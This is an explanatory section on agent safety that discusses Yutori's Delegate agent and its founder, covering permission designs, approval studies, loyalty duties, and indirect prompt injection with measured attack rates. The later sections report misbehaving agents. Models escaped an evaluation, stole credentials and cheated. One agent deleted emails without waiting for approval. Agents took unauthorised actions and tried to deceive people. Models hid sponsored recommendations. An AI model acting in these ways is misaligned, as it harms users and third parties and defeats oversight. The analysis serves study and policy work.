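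Cases are harder when the agent doesn't realize there is anything to lose. Suppose Delegate forwards an email thread to a supplier without noticing that an older message at the bottom gives the customer's maximum budget. It will estimate that an error is unlikely and that any loss would be small. Both estimates are wrong because of the same misunderstanding, so the calculation fails just when the user needs it.

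Delegate also runs recurring tasks, and a misunderstanding that wastes $1 a week wastes $52 over a year. At a 3% chance of error, the expected loss for the year is $1.56, which is enough to justify asking the user one question at the start, even though the expected loss for a single week is not. One question may still be too few, because Batra said that agents that monitor a topic for months can slowly drift away from the original request, so the user's approval in January may not fit what the agent is doing in June.

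Other companies avoid some of these estimates by using fixed lists. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the company's agent, Work, asks before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in an outside system. The user can approve the action once or allow that function for the rest of the session. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including granting authorisations and changing the permission settings themselves.

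A fixed list wastes some of the user's attention because it treats a harmless calendar entry like an important one. But it would have stopped the email to the supplier, since the agent would have had to ask even if it didn't recognise the danger. A list is also easier to learn. People in Parikh's 2018 experiment got better at predicting a model by seeing what it did, and a Delegate user could soon learn that the agent always asks before sending an email. Learning when its confidence will be high is much harder. The calculation suits purchases, which have a price, but a list is better for messages and changes to permissions.

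Any such list would have to grow as the agent becomes able to do more. If Delegate gains Navigator n2's ability to operate whole desktops, for example, users will need to decide whether it may delete a file or change a system setting without asking. Yutori announced no change to the permission levels in its product updates between Delegate's launch and late July 2026, all of which concern Navigator.

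## Her position in the debate on agent safety and autonomy

The argument over whether people should delegate to software is older than today's web agents. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) argued the two sides in a pair of conference debates. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, wanted people to operate software themselves, through displays that respond at once and let them undo each step. He thought people who stay in control can take responsibility for the result. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, replied that the web was too large and changeable for this and that overloaded people have to delegate. She wanted software to act as "extra eyes or extra ears" and extra hands. Kasbah, a system from her group, would sell a second-hand CD for its owner, who might tell it to start at $12, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months.

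Parikh is not known to have commented on the debate, but her statements put her close to Maes. She told SiliconANGLE that chat is "a much more reactive way of engaging with AI", and Maes had defined agents partly by their ability to take the initiative. Scouts keeps watch for users, and Delegate acts for them. But the founders' 2025 essay, which describes a world where nobody has to use the web directly, went further than Maes did. Maes said that agents complement good interfaces and that users "must never feel out of control".

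Current disputes are largely about what that control consists of. Parikh has partly addressed two of them: how much an agent should do alone and when it should interrupt the user. She has made no known public statement on liability for an agent's mistakes, malicious web pages or agents that cheat, so her views on these are unknown.

### How much autonomy is acceptable

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people hand over, the greater the risk to them. In a simple system, an error might make the model choose the wrong tool. Over several steps errors cascade, and with full autonomy nothing limits how far the outcome can stray from what people wanted. Misplaced trust adds to the damage. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent and extracts confidential information can use that information to harm the user's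 finances and find further victims.

Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They base their case on an analysis of values and product descriptions, and do not measure how harm grows with autonomy.

Their definition also doesn't fit household agents well. Navigator n1.5 writes small programs to fill in forms, which moves it towards the top of their scale, though this is hardly more dangerous than typing. An agent that can only click would rank lower but could still empty a bank account. For a household, the accounts an agent can reach probably matter more than whether it writes code.

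*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, repeats the claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Coding agents already come close to full autonomy as Mitchell and colleagues define it. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent, which writes and runs programs, start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

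K. J. Kevin Feng and two colleagues at the University of Washington wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on levels of autonomy, which ranks agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs everything, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver only clears obstacles or approves consequential actions, and an observer can only watch and press an emergency off switch. Delegate's permission levels roughly match the upper part of this scale, but Yutori has published too few details for a closer comparison.

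| Delegate's permission level | Closest role for the user | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | Consultant | Delegate draws up a plan, and the user can correct it before anything happens |
| Limited actions | Approver | Delegate works alone until it reaches an action outside its limits |
| Wider range of actions | Approver for "sensitive" actions, close to observer for the rest | Delegate may finish an action before the user sees it |

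Even at the widest level the user is not a pure observer, since they can revoke Delegate's access to their apps.

Parikh's remark that agents should ask for attention only when they need something closely matches the approver's role. Feng and colleagues consider that role suited to work with many low-stakes decisions, which describes most digital chores. The unsolved problems they list are that an agent may fail to recognise a consequential action and that a user who has lost interest may approve whatever appears.

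They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find the least human involvement the agent needs, evaluators would first run it without help, then allow approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed a set share of its tasks. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent gained new tools, for example if Delegate became able to operate whole desktops. A certificate would also give customers independent evidence of when Delegate stops to ask, whereas Yutori uses the word "sensitive" without defining it.

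Based on Yutori's description of its controls, Delegate is the kind of semi-autonomous agent that Mitchell and colleagues prefer. Neither Parikh nor the company is known to have said whether there should be a limit on agents' autonomy.

### Whether approvals catch mistakes

The best data on approvals come from programmers. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a study of its users. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

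Experienced users seem to have switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in. Part of the difference may be that people who distrust an agent are less likely to reach their 750th session. Users also have to be watching to step in, and people who delegate chores so they can stop thinking about them usually aren't watching.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on how well people check what they approve. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught six that the check had let through, so using both would have blocked only 89.6%. Testers grew less careful over a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after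 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its automated check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. The company also reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence because most of those commands were probably harmless.

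These results matter for the rule, derived from Horvitz's work, that an agent should ask when the expected loss exceeds the cost of interrupting. The rule assumed that the user catches every mistake. If the user catches only a share *d* of them, asking is worthwhile only when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

For a $40 ticket, a 3% chance of error and an interruption that costs 50 cents, asking the user first is worthwhile only if they catch at least 42% of mistakes. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, asking would save an average of 16 cents, less than the interruption costs, so Delegate would do better to buy the ticket without asking. Someone looking at the word "Sunday" on a ticket will probably catch more mistakes than a tester reading a computer command, but Yutori has published no figure for its own customers.

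Evidence on everyday tasks is more limited. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a web agent that lists its steps and asks before irreversible actions. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in a basket ended with a wrong result, as did ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the basket held two.

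The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but the result agrees with the 2018 study that Parikh co-wrote, in which explanations did not help people predict a model's behavior. It is a reason to be cautious about relying on Delegate's logs.

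People appear to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its permission requests. Some may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because they caught a mistake, but a rejection still suggests that they read it. This favours the design Parikh described to Fortune (2025), in which an agent ordering food offers a few options to review, because users can press "approve" without the thought needed to choose between two dishes. Her preference for few interruptions may also help, since the testers' attention fell as prompts piled up. No published data from Delegate supports either idea.

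### Loyalty and liability

Maes foresaw another problem with delegation. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers quotes her 1995 prediction that people would ask who is responsible when an agent buys something they don't want.

For human agents, such as brokers and lawyers, American law has an answer. The agent owes the client loyalty, disclosure of relevant facts, care, and obedience to lawful instructions, and is liable for harm caused by a breach. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that AI agents cannot meet any of these duties:

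- Loyalty fails because the companies that train, host and adapt the model shape its behaviour along with the user.
- Disclosure fails because an AI agent cannot reliably inspect its own reasoning.
- Care fails because agents make too many mistakes, and no professional standard exists to judge them by.
- Obedience fails because agents routinely break lawful instructions and follow unlawful ones.

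Lawsuits do not deter the software either, because the software has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. A customer could try to sue one of the companies involved instead, but would struggle to prove which company caused the mistake.

Their evidence on loyalty includes a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when the operator instructed them to. The models did this by omitting information and framing the choice, without lying explicitly, so a customer would have had little chance of noticing.

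Companies can be held to a duty even if their software can't. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a duty of loyalty for the firms that train and deploy agents, especially in fields such as finance and health care. They doubt that disclosing conflicts of interest is enough, because a user may never see the options the agent passed over. Their main example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites even though Amazon gains from keeping shoppers in its own app. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs the company's own products against the alternatives. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense.

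Putting the duty on companies answers the objection that software has nothing to lose, but it does not settle who caused a particular mistake. If Delegate buys a Sunday ticket instead of a Saturday one, the cause might be Yutori's training, the model it started from, or a confusing page on the cinema's website. Yutori trains Navigator further and runs the product, so it controls more of the process than a company that only puts an interface on somebody else's model. That makes Yutori a reasonable first place to send the $40 claim, though not always the right one.

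Yutori's public promises are narrower than a duty of loyalty. On its sign-up page, Yutori describes Delegate as an agent built to work "on your behalf", and on its page for administrators it promises that customers' data is "never sold or trained on". Its privacy policy allows third parties to use tracking technology on its services for advertising, and lets users opt out where state law treats this as selling or sharing data. The promise and the policy may concern different data, such as customers' email in the first case and records of visits to Yutori's website in the second. Neither covers how Delegate should choose between two shops. No known rule forbids it from favouring shops that pay Yutori, though there is no evidence that it does so.

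### Malicious pages and agents that cheat

A web agent has to read text that strangers wrote. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in a web page, hoping the agent will treat them as the user's. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls this the primary new threat to all browsers that contain agents, and notes that the instructions can appear even in user reviews. The attack is possible because the model processes the user's request and the page's text together and cannot reliably tell who wrote what.

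Defences have improved, but unevenly. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% attack success rate against an earlier version of its browser agent was a "meaningful risk". For the August 2026 comparison, it commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated check switched on, and only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with a similar check and 19.03% without one. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks, and the Claude models could still be vulnerable to scenarios outside the 72 tested.

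Since models differ so much, customers would need a rate measured for Delegate, and Yutori is not known to have published one. Snyk's *yutori-browse* (2026), an automated security audit, rated one of Yutori's browsing tools a medium risk because it reads arbitrary public websites. That would apply to almost any web agent, and the audit reported no attack. Working from screenshots is not enough protection, because an instruction in a review also appears on the screen. Delegate's read-only default and approval requests could limit the damage, provided the user reads the requests.

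Agents can also behave dishonestly without an attacker. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped an evaluation's closed environment. The models stole credentials and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's internal systems and cheat on the evaluation. This single incident isn't enough to estimate how often agents would behave dishonestly in everyday tasks such as ordering groceries.

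Yutori has addressed cheating more directly than malicious web pages, by testing Navigator's verifiers. This should discourage cheating during training, but Yutori does not appear to have published how often Navigator cheats when customers use it.

### Harm to people other than the user

Parikh's known statements on trust concern how a product might fail its own user, by making mistakes or demanding too much attention. An agent can also harm other people while serving its user well. Suppose Delegate reserves tables at four restaurants while its user decides where to eat. Three of the restaurants may be left with empty tables. Asking the user for approval would not prevent this, because the user benefits from the extra reservations, and a duty of loyalty to the user might even encourage it.

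Recent incidents include harm to users and to other people. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told an agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, but it deleted emails without waiting. They also report that in 19 of 122 test cases at the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions outside the limits of the test, including attempts to deceive real people, who had delegated nothing and could not set the agents' permissions.

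Mitchell and colleagues also list job losses as a risk, and no setting in a personal agent can address that. Parikh has made no known statement on harm to third parties or society, and the controls that Yutori advertises protect customers and their employers. A restaurant could protect itself by limiting each customer to one reservation if it had the kind of interface for agents that Lù and colleagues want websites to build. Yutori predicts that most sites will never build such an interface, which would leave Yutori to set the limit.
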